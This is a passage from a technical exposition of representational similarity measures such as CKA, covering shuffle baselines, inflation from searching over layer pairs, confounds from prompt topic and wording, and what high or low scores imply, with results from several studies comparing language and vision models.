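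They also correct a point in Murphy and colleagues' interpretation. Debiased CKA corrects for the number of inputs, not the number of columns, even though it gives zero for unrelated random matrices of any width. The ordinary score for such matrices would also fall to zero if the number of inputs grew without limit and the widths stayed the same. When the true similarity is above zero, debiased CKA still depends on how many columns were sampled.

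We normally read every coordinate of a language model's hidden state, so no columns are missing and ordinary debiased CKA is appropriate. If we keep only a random subset of coordinates to save memory, debiased CKA can be too low. With a participation ratio of 100 and 100 coordinates from each model, it would be about half its proper value.

The column correction is not a safe default either. Gröger and colleagues tested it on simulated data with a shared signal and independent columns, and the corrected score stayed near its maximum even where debiased CKA and the calibrated score were much lower. This is probably because the correction estimates the similarity of a larger, unobserved set of columns, in which the independent noise would average out. That similarity is worth estimating for a brain region, but usually not for a hidden state that we have in full.

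### The best of many layer pairs

So far, the comparison has used one layer from each model. Many studies instead compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, because nobody knows in advance which layers will be most alike. Taking the maximum inflates the score in two ways.

Picking the highest score from many layer pairs favours pairs that scored high by chance. With 1,000 prompts, debiased CKA has a standard deviation of 0.0014 over shuffles. Comparing every layer of a 32-layer model with every layer of a 28-layer model gives 896 scores. If these were independent and normally distributed, the highest would on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above zero, or 0.005. With 100 prompts, it would be 0.05. Neighbouring layers are similar, so there are fewer than 896 independent chances and the real effect should usually be smaller.

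Gröger and colleagues give an upper bound for this effect that holds even when the scores depend on one another. The expected maximum exceeds the mean of a single score by at most an amount proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of layer pairs. Doubling the depth of both models therefore raises the bound only slightly.

A second and often larger problem with ordinary CKA is that its baseline varies from layer to layer with the participation ratio. Suppose that with 1,001 prompts, most layers have a participation ratio of 10, but one layer in each model has a ratio of 200. Most layer pairs then have a baseline of 0.01, while the pair of high-ratio layers has a baseline of 0.20. The maximum will be near 0.20 even if the models are unrelated, and almost none of that is due to chance variation. A larger model can have a higher maximum simply because one of its layers spreads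 the variance over more directions.

### Shuffling the whole search

The remedy is to repeat the entire search for each shuffle:

1. Compute all the layer-pair scores and record the highest.
2. Draw one random order of the prompts and apply it to every layer of model B.
3. Recompute all the layer-pair scores and record the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and compare the observed maximum with the shuffled maxima. The p-value and calibrated score are computed as before.

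Each shuffle should use the same prompt order for every layer of model B because the layers are not independent. Two neighbouring layers that are almost identical should stay that way after the shuffle, so that they count as one chance of a high score rather than two. Drawing a new order for each layer would create more separate chances than in the real search, which would tend to raise the threshold and hide weak similarities.

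Westfall and Young described this kind of procedure, called maxT, in 1993. It also works for other summaries, such as the average of the five highest scores, as long as each shuffle goes through the same steps. At the speed Gröger and colleagues report, 200 shuffles for 896 layer pairs would take about 18 seconds on one graphics card.

In simulated pairs of models with between 2 and 128 layers of unrelated random numbers, the highest ordinary CKA rose with the number of layers, while the calibrated maximum did not. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave scores that rose with the number of layers, because this corrects the baselines but not the increase that comes from picking the highest of many scores.

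### The trend with model size after calibration

Gröger and colleagues then revisited Huh and colleagues' claim that more capable language models resemble vision models more closely. They compared all 204 pairings of 12 language models and 17 vision models on 1,024 images and their captions. The models' widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of images to eight times that number. For each pair of models, they took the highest score over all layers and calibrated it by repeating the whole search with the image-caption pairings shuffled.

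The table shows how strongly each measure's score was correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that models are converging on shared neighbourhoods (which inputs are close to which), but that there is little evidence that their whole geometry is converging. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

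Neighbour overlap hardly changed because its baseline, about 0.01 for ten neighbours here, is the same for every layer of every model, whatever the width. CKA's baseline varies by layer and model, so correcting for it could change the models' ranking.

After calibration, linear CKA still tended to be higher for more capable models, but much less consistently than before, with a correlation of 0.45.

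### The reply from Shi and colleagues

Shi and colleagues attribute the lost trend to calibrating a maximum. When the best score comes from a search over layers, the threshold tends to track the highest baseline of any layer pair, and that pair may not have the highest observed score.

Suppose a small language model has a best score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, which gives a calibrated score of 0.20/0.90, or 0.22. A larger model has a best score of 0.35, but one of its other layers has a high participation ratio and raises the threshold to 0.20, so its calibrated score is 0.15/0.80, or 0.19. Calibration reverses the models' ranking, even though the layers that produced the larger model's best score may have had a baseline close to zero.

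To test this, Shi and colleagues compared four families of language models with the same 17 vision models. They again measured the trend as the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its score.

| Family | Sizes (billion parameters) | Trend in highest CKA | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56–7.1 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7–30 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3–13 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
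| Pythia | 0.07–6.9 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold followed the highest baseline. Shi and colleagues predicted the thresholds for the last three families from each model's own hidden states before computing any scores for the new models. This is good evidence for the mechanism. In Pythia, the highest CKA rose by 0.024 with each doubling of model size, while the threshold rose by only 0.006, so the trend remained. In the other families, the highest baseline grew at least as fast as the score, and the trend disappeared or reversed.

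Pythia's result also went against their preregistered prediction that calibration would lower its trend by at least 0.10. The trend fell by only 0.04. The general account still fits, because the outcome depends on which of the two quantities grows faster, but they did not correctly predict which one would for Pythia.

With layers fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the trend in CKA kept its sign after calibration in every family. This result applies to states preprocessed as Huh and colleagues did. As we saw earlier, other preprocessing can reverse the trend at a fixed layer. Calibration changed the trends in debiased CKA and neighbour overlap by at most 0.06 in any family, as expected for measures whose baseline is the same in every layer.

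### How far the reply goes

The reply shows that a calibrated maximum can produce a misleading trend, but it doesn't establish that the whole geometry converges. A debiased score can be stable under calibration and still fall as models grow.

One LLaMA-1 result is especially hard to explain if the only problem was subtracting the baseline of the wrong layers. Calibrating each layer pair against its own shuffles before taking the maximum should have fixed that problem, and Shi and colleagues expected the trend to keep its sign under this method. It still reversed, to −0.88. The baselines of the best layers may have grown with model size, in which case part of the original rise was inflation.

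The two studies also seem to disagree about debiased CKA. Its trend fell from 0.65 to −0.01 in Gröger and colleagues' study but barely moved in Shi and colleagues' study. Some of the difference might arise because Gröger and colleagues pooled models from three families and ranked them by capability, while Shi and colleagues ranked models by size within one family at a time. But debiased CKA has a baseline of zero in every layer, so the highest-baseline argument can't explain the fall.

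Some of these figures also rest on very few models. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have three sizes each, and three sizes can appear in only six orders, so no trend in either family can have an exact p-value below 1/6. For each vision model, the rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. All 17 vision models are compared with the same three language models, so averaging over them makes the figure look more precise than it is. Depth and width also grow with size in these families, so it is difficult to tell which of them is responsible for a trend.

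For two language models, we can avoid much of the dispute by splitting the prompts at random into two halves. We use debiased CKA on the first half to find the most similar pair of layers, then compute the score and the shuffle null for that pair on the second half. The search can't inflate the second score because it didn't use those prompts, and the null is computed for the same pair of layers as the score. However, each step has only half the prompts. Paraphrases of the same prompt also have to stay in the same half, or the second half would partly repeat the first.

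## Similarity that comes from the prompts, which the shuffle does not remove

A score that beats every shuffle rules out only the explanation that the pairing of prompts carries no information. Suppose half the prompts are in English and half in German, and both models place the two languages far apart. A shuffle pairs many English prompts with German ones, so the shuffled scores fall far below the observed score. The same can happen with topic, length, template or shared words, as long as both models encode the property. Debiasing and calibration don't remove this similarity, because they correct only for chance agreement.

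### Two topics and nothing else in common

Suppose we have 1,000 prompts, half about cooking and half about law. Two models each separate the topics along one direction with a variance of 100. Each model also has 50 directions, each with a variance of 1, along which prompts on the same topic differ. These 50 directions are unrelated between the two models.

Linear CKA weights each pair of components by the product of their variances, so the topic direction contributes 100 × 100 = 10,000 to the numerator. The squared variances in each model sum to 100² + 50 × 1² = 10,050, so CKA is about 10,000/10,050, or 0.995. Each model has a participation ratio of 150²/10,050, or 2.24, which gives a shuffle baseline of 2.24/999, or 0.002. A random shuffle of the prompts will almost never score close to 0.995.

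A third of each model's variance has no counterpart in the other, and the similarity of two cooking prompts in model A does not help predict their similarity in model B. The models still match almost perfectly on every test so far.

A restricted shuffle, which reorders prompts only within their own topic, reveals this. It keeps the topic direction matched, and the average shuffled score stays at 0.995. The observed score is typical of this null distribution, so the p-value is as likely to be 0.8 as 0.2.

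The table adds a second case, in which the 50 small directions match as well.

| | Only the topic is shared | Everything is shared |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.995 | 1 |
| Mean over ordinary shuffles | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Mean over within-topic shuffles | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| CKA after subtracting each topic's mean | 0.05 | 1 |

For the last row, we subtract from each hidden state the average state for its topic, which removes the topic direction and leaves the other 50. The 0.05 is the chance score for unrelated states with 50 dimensions of equal variance on 1,000 prompts. The score after subtracting topic means measures how much the models share beyond topic, whereas the raw score can only vary between 0.995 and 1.

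### Dogs and cars

A similar effect occurs in vision models when images fall into clear categories. *Dogs aren't Cars*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual images, and that category agreement dominates whenever the images span many categories. Its results come from winning entries to *The Re-Align Hackathon*, a contest at the ICLR 2026 Workshop on Representational Alignment. Entrants chose the 20 most similar models from a fixed list in one track and 1,000 images on which the models differ most in the other.

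*Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, which describes the leading entry in the second track, explains the reasoning with a short piece of algebra. Write the activation matrix as X = M + W, where each row of M is the mean of that image's category and W holds the deviations from it. The Gram matrix is then

XXᵀ = MMᵀ + MWᵀ + WMᵀ + WWᵀ.

When the categories are well separated, MMᵀ is by far the largest term, and it is similar across competent classifiers. If all the images belong to one category, every row of M is the same, so centring removes M and leaves only WWᵀ.

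The entry therefore used only pictures of dogs and their wild relatives. From 6,250 candidates, a search selected the 1,000 that gave the lowest average CKA among 25 stand-in models. On the contest's set of about 141 vision models, the average CKA was about 0.45. This figure reflects both the restriction to these animals and the search, so we can't tell from it how much the restriction alone would lower the score.

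The restriction removes the coarse difference between dogs and everything else. *Dogs aren't Cars* overstates this effect when it claims that the restriction removes the categorical signal entirely. The pictures still cover 118 breeds and 7 wild species, and many vision models learn to tell those breeds apart. Likewise, a list of language model prompts only about cooking would still include both baking and frying.

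In the other track, the models with the lowest capacity aligned most tightly. *Dogs aren't Cars* suggests that such models lack the capacity for idiosyncratic representations and rely instead on the categories that any competent classifier learns. Inflation from width is unlikely to explain the alignment, because small models are usually narrow and narrow models tend to have lower baselines.

### High scores when the models fail

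*Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge*, a 2026 workshop paper, trained small Transformers and two kinds of recurrent network (LSTMs and GRUs, which read a sequence one step at a time) on five artificial tasks. CKA between architectures stayed moderate even when all the models performed near chance, which suggests that it doesn't mainly measure shared competence. The paper concludes that the similarity can come from shared heuristics or from structure in the data.

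The same study also found differences that the data alone can't explain. On a task with nested brackets, a normalised convergence index was 0.90 between the two recurrent designs but only 0.55 to 0.68 between them and the Transformer, although all three read the same sequences. The recurrent networks were also substantially better at the tasks, so the effects of architecture and competence are hard to separate.

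In a related result, *Convergence Without Understanding* found that large language models had more similar states on problems that few of them solved. The average linear CKA between models was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most 4 of 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 problems that at least 10 solved. Models' states were also more similar on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same answer (0.906).

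The problems came from four benchmarks with different formats, so the hard and easy groups could differ in much besides difficulty. Splitting the results by benchmark partly controls for this. CKA was still higher on hard problems than on easy ones, by 0.110 for science questions and 0.084 for questions about common misconceptions. The gap was negligible for sentence completion and reversed for school mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Hard problems therefore don't always have higher CKA, but models clearly don't need to answer correctly for CKA to be high.

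Neuroscientists have run into the same problem. Dujmovic et al. (2024), in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, showed in simulations that two systems can have very similar geometries while classifying objects in qualitatively different ways, when the features they rely on vary together across the images. Similarly, one language model might group prompts by legal vocabulary and another by formality. If all the legal prompts are formal and all the recipes are chatty, CKA can't distinguish the two ways of grouping.

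### Finding the property responsible

Carefully built prompts let us measure which properties organise a model's geometry. Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2024) did this for 43 language models from 10 families in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* They generated about 7,700 sentences with 12 known linguistic features, such as the type of relative clause, and balanced them so that the features were largely independent. For each layer, they fitted a weighted distance over the features to predict the distances between hidden states. They measured each feature's importance by how much the prediction worsened when they scrambled that feature.

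Jalouzot and colleagues call a layer's profile of importances its linguistic signature. Layer 14 of Pythia-6.9B and layer 21 of Mamba-790M had similar signatures, although the two models have different kinds of architecture. In both layers, sentences clustered by the type of relative clause. Layer 16 of Qwen3-4B showed little of this clustering, even though Qwen3-4B is closer to the Pythia model in design and size.

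Across whole models, release date and family were the strongest predictors of similar signatures. Size, depth and amount of training data mattered less, and architecture class contributed little. These results describe similarity between signatures, not CKA scores. The features also explain only part of the geometry. The rank correlation between predicted and actual distances was 0.5 to 0.7 in middle layers and about 0.2 near the beginning and end.

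Jalouzot and colleagues kept only the hidden state at the final full stop. They also tried joining the states of all the tokens, but dropped that version because the distances mostly reflected which specific words were in the sentence. A CKA score from joined states could be high simply because both models had read the same words.

Prompts written for an experiment show which properties can produce agreement, but ordinary prompt lists are not balanced for those properties. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* that similarity measured on one dataset need not hold on another. Repeating a comparison on several prompt lists is an easy precaution, though all the lists may share the same confound.

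### Stricter shuffles

We can extend the within-topic shuffle to any property we can label. For length, we sort the prompts by number of tokens, cut the sorted list into bands, and shuffle only within each band. We can also combine properties, so that a short cooking prompt changes places only with another short cooking prompt.

Wide bands leave some of the effect of prompt length in place. If a band runs from 20 to 60 tokens, length differences within it will still add to the similarity between two models that both encode length, and the observed score will exceed the null. Narrow bands control length better but make the test weaker. With two prompts in each band, a shuffle leaves half the prompts in place on average, so the shuffled scores stay close to the observed one.

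Shuffling prompts within each topic controls only for the topics we labeled. If the score exceeds those from the within-topic shuffle, the models share some similarity beyond these topics, but it could still come from subtopics.

In *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared image models with text models on captioned photographs. They re-paired images and captions using similarity instead of labels, giving every image the caption of a different but similar image. A separate text model chose the new captions, so the choice didn't depend on the models under test.

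After this complete replacement, CKA between an image model and a text model was 0.66, higher than the 0.46 found when 80% of the original captions were kept and the rest were shuffled at random. Most of this comparison used a Gaussian kernel, but CKA was also higher after complete replacement with a linear kernel.

A replaced caption might still describe the new image well, so two people judged a sample of 400 image-caption pairs. Both called the caption wrong in a weighted 61% of cases. On the pairs that both judged wrong, CKA kept 90% of its margin over random pairing. In a wider test on 22 image-text models, neighbour overlap with 50 neighbours kept about three quarters of its margin, while the models' accuracy at ranking an image's assigned caption first kept about a tenth.

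Weng and colleagues explain the result by writing CKA as a sum over pairs of items. Scale K and L so that each has a norm of 1, and let Kᵢ be the row of K for item i. Then

CKA = (1/n) Σ ⟨Kᵢ − Kⱼ, Lᵢ − Lⱼ⟩,

where the sum runs over all pairs i < j. Each term measures whether the two models agree about how items i and j differ. Most pairs in a varied dataset are very different, and they also have the larger terms. Pairs in which one caption was among the other's ten nearest made up 1.7% of all pairs but only 0.26% of CKA.

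The formula also explains why random shuffling lowers the measured similarity so much. If 80% of the captions stay in place, only about 64% of image pairs keep both of their correct captions. Swapping captions between similar images changes many more pairs, but each only slightly.

The same method applies to two language models. We use a third model to match each prompt with a similar one, rearrange Y accordingly, and recompute CKA. If CKA barely falls, the original score is not evidence that the models agree about individual prompts.

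### Untrained models and word counts

Some agreement needs no learning at all. To measure it, we can give two models random weights, keep their designs and tokenizers, and run the same prompts through them. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports an average CKA of 0.864 between such models, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. (The trained figure is lower than those by difficulty, presumably because it covers different layers.)

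A rough calculation suggests that two untrained models have similar Gram matrices because they received similar words. With random weights, attention spreads almost evenly over the earlier tokens, so the last token's state is roughly its own vector plus an average of the vectors before it. Those vectors are also random, and random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The inner product of two prompts' states therefore depends mostly on how many tokens the prompts share.

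*Convergence Without Understanding* concludes that much of the observed convergence is architectural rather than learned, but the figures don't quite establish that. Training could replace a geometry based on word overlap with a different one that models also share, in which case the trained score of 0.612 would have little to do with the untrained score of 0.864. The scores are also for ordinary CKA, and untrained states probably spread their variance over more directions, which raises the baseline. Comparing a trained Llama with an untrained Qwen would also help. If trained Llama resembles trained Qwen much more than it resembles untrained Qwen, training has produced a good part of the similarity.

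We can also measure word overlap directly by counting how often each word occurs in each prompt, treating the counts as an activation matrix, and computing its centred Gram matrix, W. Linear CKA between W and each model's centred Gram matrix shows how closely that model's geometry follows vocabulary. Suppose both models score 0.9 against W. If the parts of their Gram matrices that W doesn't account for are unrelated, the models will score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 against each other. Their score can't fall below 0.62 in any case, because two matrices that are both this similar to W must also be similar to each other. A CKA of 0.8 between the models would then be no evidence that they share anything beyond word overlap.

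### Regressing out the input

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turn this idea into a correction in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They compute a Gram matrix K⁰ from the inputs, find the multiple of K⁰ that best fits K, and subtract it from K. They do the same for L. A remainder may have negative eigenvalues, which no Gram matrix can have, so they remove those before computing CKA from the two remainders.

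The paper's main example compares the first layers of image classifiers on 20 pictures. Two "random" networks, made by adding heavy random noise to a trained network's weights, had a CKA of 0.99. The trained network and a version fine-tuned on similar images had a CKA of only 0.95. After the correction, the related pair scored higher than the random pair, as expected, at 0.72 versus 0.43.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether the measures could distinguish pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones at each of eight successive blocks. At the fourth block, the corrected score identified all the trained pairs, while ordinary CKA identified none or 28%, depending on how the random networks were made. From the fifth block on, neither measure identified more than 4%. They suggest that the input's influence may no longer be simply additive in deeper layers, although the networks may also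 really differ there.

In the text experiment, a multilingual model was fine-tuned separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian. A version trained on a language less like English should differ more from the original. CKA showed the opposite trend, with a rank correlation of −0.36, while the corrected score gave 0.92. This is a large improvement, but the experiment covered only four languages and compared one model with fine-tuned versions of itself.

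The correction works only as well as K⁰ captures the confound. Leaving aside the step that removes negative eigenvalues, the corrected score is a partial correlation:

(s_AB − s_A0 × s_B0) / √((1 − s_A0²)(1 − s_B0²)).

Here s_AB is the CKA between the models, and s_A0 and s_B0 are their scores against K⁰. In the two-topic example, s_AB is 0.995. If K⁰ is a table of word counts that scores 0.90 against each model, the corrected score is still 0.97, and if the table scores 0.99, the corrected score is 0.75. Only a table that captures the split between topics exactly brings the score to the chance level of 0.05. A high score after regression may therefore mean only that the control was slightly imperfect.

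### Changing the words or fixing the template

A confound is sometimes easier to remove from the prompts than from the scores. Translating the prompts, as Wolfram and Schein also did, removes most shared wording. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared 36 pairs of small language models, each trained on a single language, using translations of the same sentences. In the last layer, CKA averaged 0.78 on one dataset, compared with 0.17 for shuffled sentences. Translation preserves names, numbers, length and topic, so these could still explain the similarity.

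Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, instead insert about 300 words into the same template, such as "Thinking of the following concept:" followed by the word. The prompts are therefore almost the same length. Using debiased CKA and 200 shuffles, they found that 23 base models from six families still arranged the words in similar ways.

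They also checked two simpler explanations. The agreement went beyond what they could attribute to word co-occurrence, the basis of older word representations such as Word2Vec, and it collapsed when they scrambled the surrounding context. These results make it hard to attribute all similarity between families to surface properties of the prompts. Broad categories can still contribute to the similarity, because a list of 300 words may contain animals, emotions and tools.

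### Contrastive-difference CKA

Another approach compares how hidden states change between two versions of a prompt. To study how models represent code, we could pair "Explain how to sort a list of names" with "Write a program to sort a list of names", and do the same for many other tasks. For each pair, we subtract one hidden state from the other. The differences form the rows of a matrix for each model, and we compute CKA between the two models' matrices.

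If the task adds the same vector to both versions, the subtraction removes it and leaves the effect of asking for a program rather than an explanation. The subtraction doesn't fully remove the task's contribution when the task changes that effect. For example, a request for code may move the state further for sorting than for poetry.

Gao (2026), in *Contrastive-Difference CKA Reveals Concept-Specific Structural Alignment Across Language Model Architectures*, applied this measure to six concept domains in several model families. The measure separated concept-specific similarity from general similarity where standard CKA could not. The p-value was 0.017 or less in five domains and 0.08 in the sixth, safety, a result Gao describes only as a trend. With six tests, Holm's correction would require the smallest p-value to be below about 0.008, so if the five lower p-values were all near 0.017,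 none would pass.

The similarity was only moderate, yet functional transfer between models was nearly perfect. Centring could account for part of this gap. If a concept shifts every prompt's state by the same vector, a probe can easily detect the shift, but centring subtracts its average. The measure then compares only how the shift varies from prompt to prompt.

Gao recommends using the measure to sort model pairs into broad regimes and to find unusual architectures, but warns against using it to predict transfer accuracy. Gemma was the main outlier, with a detection AUC of 0.79. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, so the detector makes a fair number of mistakes. The suggestion that similarity grows with scale is based on a single pair of 70-billion-parameter models.

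The subtraction can also introduce a confound, because any words we add to one version contribute to every difference. Two of the six concepts, code versus ordinary language and reasoning versus recall, needed no system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's text), so they are better evidence than the other four.

Hu and colleagues use a similar subtraction for words in context, subtracting a word's state in the neutral sentence from its state in, for example, a sentence about the feelings it evokes. The largest direction in these differences accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variance, compared with 67% for the topic direction in the two-topic example, so no single distinction could dominate the score in the same way.

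### Whether shared topic structure is spurious

Topic is a nuisance in some comparisons but not all. A model has to learn that a question about deposits and one about damp belong together, even though they have no words in common. If Llama and Qwen both learn this, the similarity is real and might be useful. A monitor that flags requests for legal advice needs little more than a direction that separates law from other topics. In the two-topic example, such a monitor has a good chance of working on both models after a fitted map, but a monitor that relies on finer distinctions within a topic has no chance.

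The same 0.995 would be poor evidence that the two models represent individual legal questions in the same way. To support that claim, the score has to exceed the scores from a within-topic shuffle and remain well above chance after we subtract the topic means. For the claim that training makes models converge, untrained models are the more relevant comparison, and topic structure counts as evidence if untrained models lack it.

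Topic also matters when we ask which of two models is more like a third. If Llama, Qwen and Gemma all separate the topics strongly, every pair will score near 1, and two pairs that differ greatly in their similarity within topics may score 0.996 and 0.998.

Strict controls can also remove similarity that reflects meaning. Legal prompts contain legal words, so even if a model grouped prompts perfectly by meaning, its geometry would partly match that of a table of word counts, and regression would remove the matching part. A low score after such a correction shows that the two models share little beyond what the control can predict, but the control may predict much of what they have learned.

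## What a high or low score says about two geometries

If a score exceeds the shuffled scores and passes the checks on the prompts, the two models share some geometry, but it can be hard to say how much. A CKA of exactly 1 means that K and L are proportional, so a rotation and one change of scale turn model A's centred states into model B's. All distances between prompts then agree up to a constant factor, but a score just below 1 guarantees much less.

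### How much 0.9 leaves open

A CKA of 0.9 means the best multiple of K accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the sum of squared entries in L. CKA gives large components extra weight, so neither 81% nor 90% is the fraction of variance the models share.

Linear CKA can be high even when most of each model's variance is unrelated to the other's. Suppose two models share one large component with a variance of 1, and each also has 100 small components with no counterpart in the other model. If each small component has a variance of 1/30, together they add only 100/900, or 0.11, to the sum of squared variances, so CKA is 1/1.11, or 0.9. But their total variance is 3.3, so 77% of each model's variance is unrelated to the other's. With 900 small components, each with a variance of 1/90, CKA is still 0.9 and the unrelated share is 91%.

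If all the components had equal variance, a score of 0.9 would mean that the models shared 90% of them. It therefore helps to report how much variance the first few components explain.

### An average over linear decoders

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, connect CKA to what a simple decoder can read from the hidden states. A linear decoder multiplies each hidden state by a list of weights, w, to produce one number per prompt. We want these numbers to match a target, z, such as +1 for cooking prompts and −1 for legal ones. The decoder's weights maximise

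zᵀXw / n − (b/2)‖w‖².

The first term rewards outputs that agree with the target, and the second penalises large weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives w = Xᵀz/(nb), so the decoder outputs XXᵀz/(nb) = Kz/(nb). A decoder fitted the same way to model B outputs Lz/(nb).

The inner product of the two outputs is zᵀKLz, up to a constant. If we draw the targets z at random, with variance 1 and no correlation between prompts, the average of zᵀKLz is the trace of KL, which is the numerator of CKA. Dividing by the norms of K and L gives CKA, so CKA is a normalised average agreement between the two models' decoders.

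We can check this on the four cooking and legal prompts. Choosing at random among the four targets below satisfies the condition exactly. The table leaves out the constant factor 1/(nb).

| Target for egg, butter, landlord, tenant | Output from A | Output from B | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, −1, −1 (topic) | 16 × target | 16 × target | 1,024 |
| +1, −1, +1, −1 (wording) | 4 × target | 2 × target | 32 |
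| +1, −1, −1, +1 | 0 | 2 × target | 0 |
| +1, +1, +1, +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average inner product is 264, the same ⟨K, L⟩ as before. In the third row, a linear decoder can separate egg and tenant from butter and landlord in model B, but no linear decoder can in model A. The models still have a CKA of 0.985, because an average over targets is weak evidence about any particular target.

### The assumptions behind the decoding result

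The result assumes that knowing the right answer for one prompt doesn't help predict the right answer for another. This is rarely true of real tasks. For example, a monitor for legal advice should give the landlord and tenant prompts the same answer. If we have a particular task in mind, we can instead compute zᵀKLz for its target z, which Harvey and colleagues suggest for comparisons driven by a hypothesis. They also show that the best and worst agreement over all targets of length 1 are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of (KL + LK)/2.

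Penalising only the decoder's weights gives the same outputs, up to scale, as ridge regression with a very strong penalty, which relies mostly on high-variance directions. Penalising the size of the outputs instead gives ordinary least squares, and the same average then equals the mean squared canonical correlation. Choosing between CKA and CCA therefore partly means choosing between these two decoders. A typical probe has a weaker penalty than the one CKA implies, so it may use low-variance components that hardly affect the CKA score.

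The result covers regression, not classifiers such as logistic regression, and it compares outputs on the prompts used to fit the weights. It doesn't guarantee that a decoder fitted to one model will work on the other, or that either decoder will work on new prompts.

### Deleting 97% of the components

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested how much information a model can lose before CKA falls noticeably. They took the 768-dimensional states from BERT's last layer and deleted their principal components, starting with the smallest. They then measured the distance between the reduced states and the originals, and trained a probe on the reduced states to classify sentences by sentiment.

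A distance counted as large if it exceeded the average distance between BERT models trained from different random seeds. The table shows how many components had to be deleted before each measure exceeded this level.

| Measure | Components deleted | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA detected the change only when about 23 of the 768 components remained. By then, the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to below 65%, and guessing would give 50%.

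To compute Procrustes distance, we rotate one set of states to fit the other as closely as possible and measure the difference that remains. This distance gives small components more weight than CKA does. In the earlier example, where the 50 small components that together held half the variance were unrelated, CKA was 0.98. If we scale each model's total variance to 1, the squared Procrustes distance is 1, halfway to its maximum of 2.

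CKA did better when Ding and colleagues compared different layers and random seeds. They ranked pairs of representations by distance and by difference in probe accuracy, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. On two language tasks, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.91 for CKA, 0.86 and 0.89 for Procrustes distance, and 0.76 and 0.83 for PWCCA. When they deleted components from the representations, CKA had the lowest correlation at 0.75, compared with 0.86 for Procrustes distance and 0.87 for PWCCA. CKA can therefore track useful differences between layers and still miss the loss of small components.

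### A change that probes detect and CKA barely registers

More recently, in *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 100 queries through 17 chat models, with and without 20 system prompts. The system prompts fell into five categories: minimal instructions, personas, safety rules, output formats and subject areas. For each query, they computed linear CKA between the hidden states with and without the system prompt, using the query's tokens as rows, and then averaged the scores over the queries.

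In the 14 models of up to 14 billion parameters, trained probes identified the category of the system prompt with an average accuracy of 97.8%, and at least 85% at every layer. Chance accuracy was 21%. CKA stayed between 0.88 and 1.0. The hidden states at every layer therefore contained information about the system prompt, even though many of the CKA scores were close to a perfect match.

Two features of CKA help explain this. The first is that centring, as we saw with contrastive differences, removes any vector added equally to every state, even though a probe can detect it. The probes here also had an especially easy task, because Usama and Chang trained them on the difference between the states with and without the system prompt, and taking that difference removes much of the query's own content.

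CKA also falls very little when the states change slightly. Usama and Chang prove that a small change lowers CKA in proportion to the square of the change's size. If one change lowers the score by 0.01, the same change at a tenth of the size lowers it by about 0.0001. CKA is a cosine, and cosines behave this way near their maximum, so the result applies equally to comparisons between two model families.

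The experiment compares tokens within one model, so it doesn't measure how often two families with a high CKA differ in this way. A high CKA also doesn't show that a system prompt has little effect, because adding a constant vector to the hidden states can change a model's behaviour without changing CKA at all. Usama and Chang find that safety prompts push CKA below 0.95 in only 7.3% of layers on average, compared with 50.3% for personas, and conclude that safety prompts hardly restructure the computation. But they also cite work that traces refusal to a single direction in the hidden states, so a safety prompt could change refusal while CKA stays high.

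One experiment gives evidence that CKA is related to behaviour. In 16 of 17 models, replacing the states in the five layers with the lowest CKA with those from the run without a system prompt changed the output more than doing the same in the five layers with the highest CKA. But the experiment used coding questions and measured how much of the answer looked like code, so it is weak evidence about refusals.

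### Moving some of the prompts

A low score can be misleading too. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a set of activations with a copy in which some of the points had moved together in one direction. They prove that as the distance moved grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

f/(1 − f) × ‖m‖²/s × √PR.

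Here f is the fraction of points that stay in place, m is the mean of those points' centred states, s is the average squared length of all the centred states, and PR is the participation ratio of the original. Once the shift is large enough, the copy's Gram matrix contains almost no information except which points moved. The formula gives the CKA between the original geometry and this split into moved and unmoved points.

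In model A, we can move the two "What can" prompts by 10 along the second coordinate, so that the butter prompt goes from (2, −1) to (2, −11) and the tenant prompt from (−2, −1) to (−2, −11). The first coordinate still separates cooking from law, and the same classifier works with the same margin. But CKA with the original geometry falls from 1 to 0.35, and it approaches 0.24 as we move the prompts further. If we moved the two legal prompts instead, CKA would approach 0.97, because the division between topics already dominated the original geometry.

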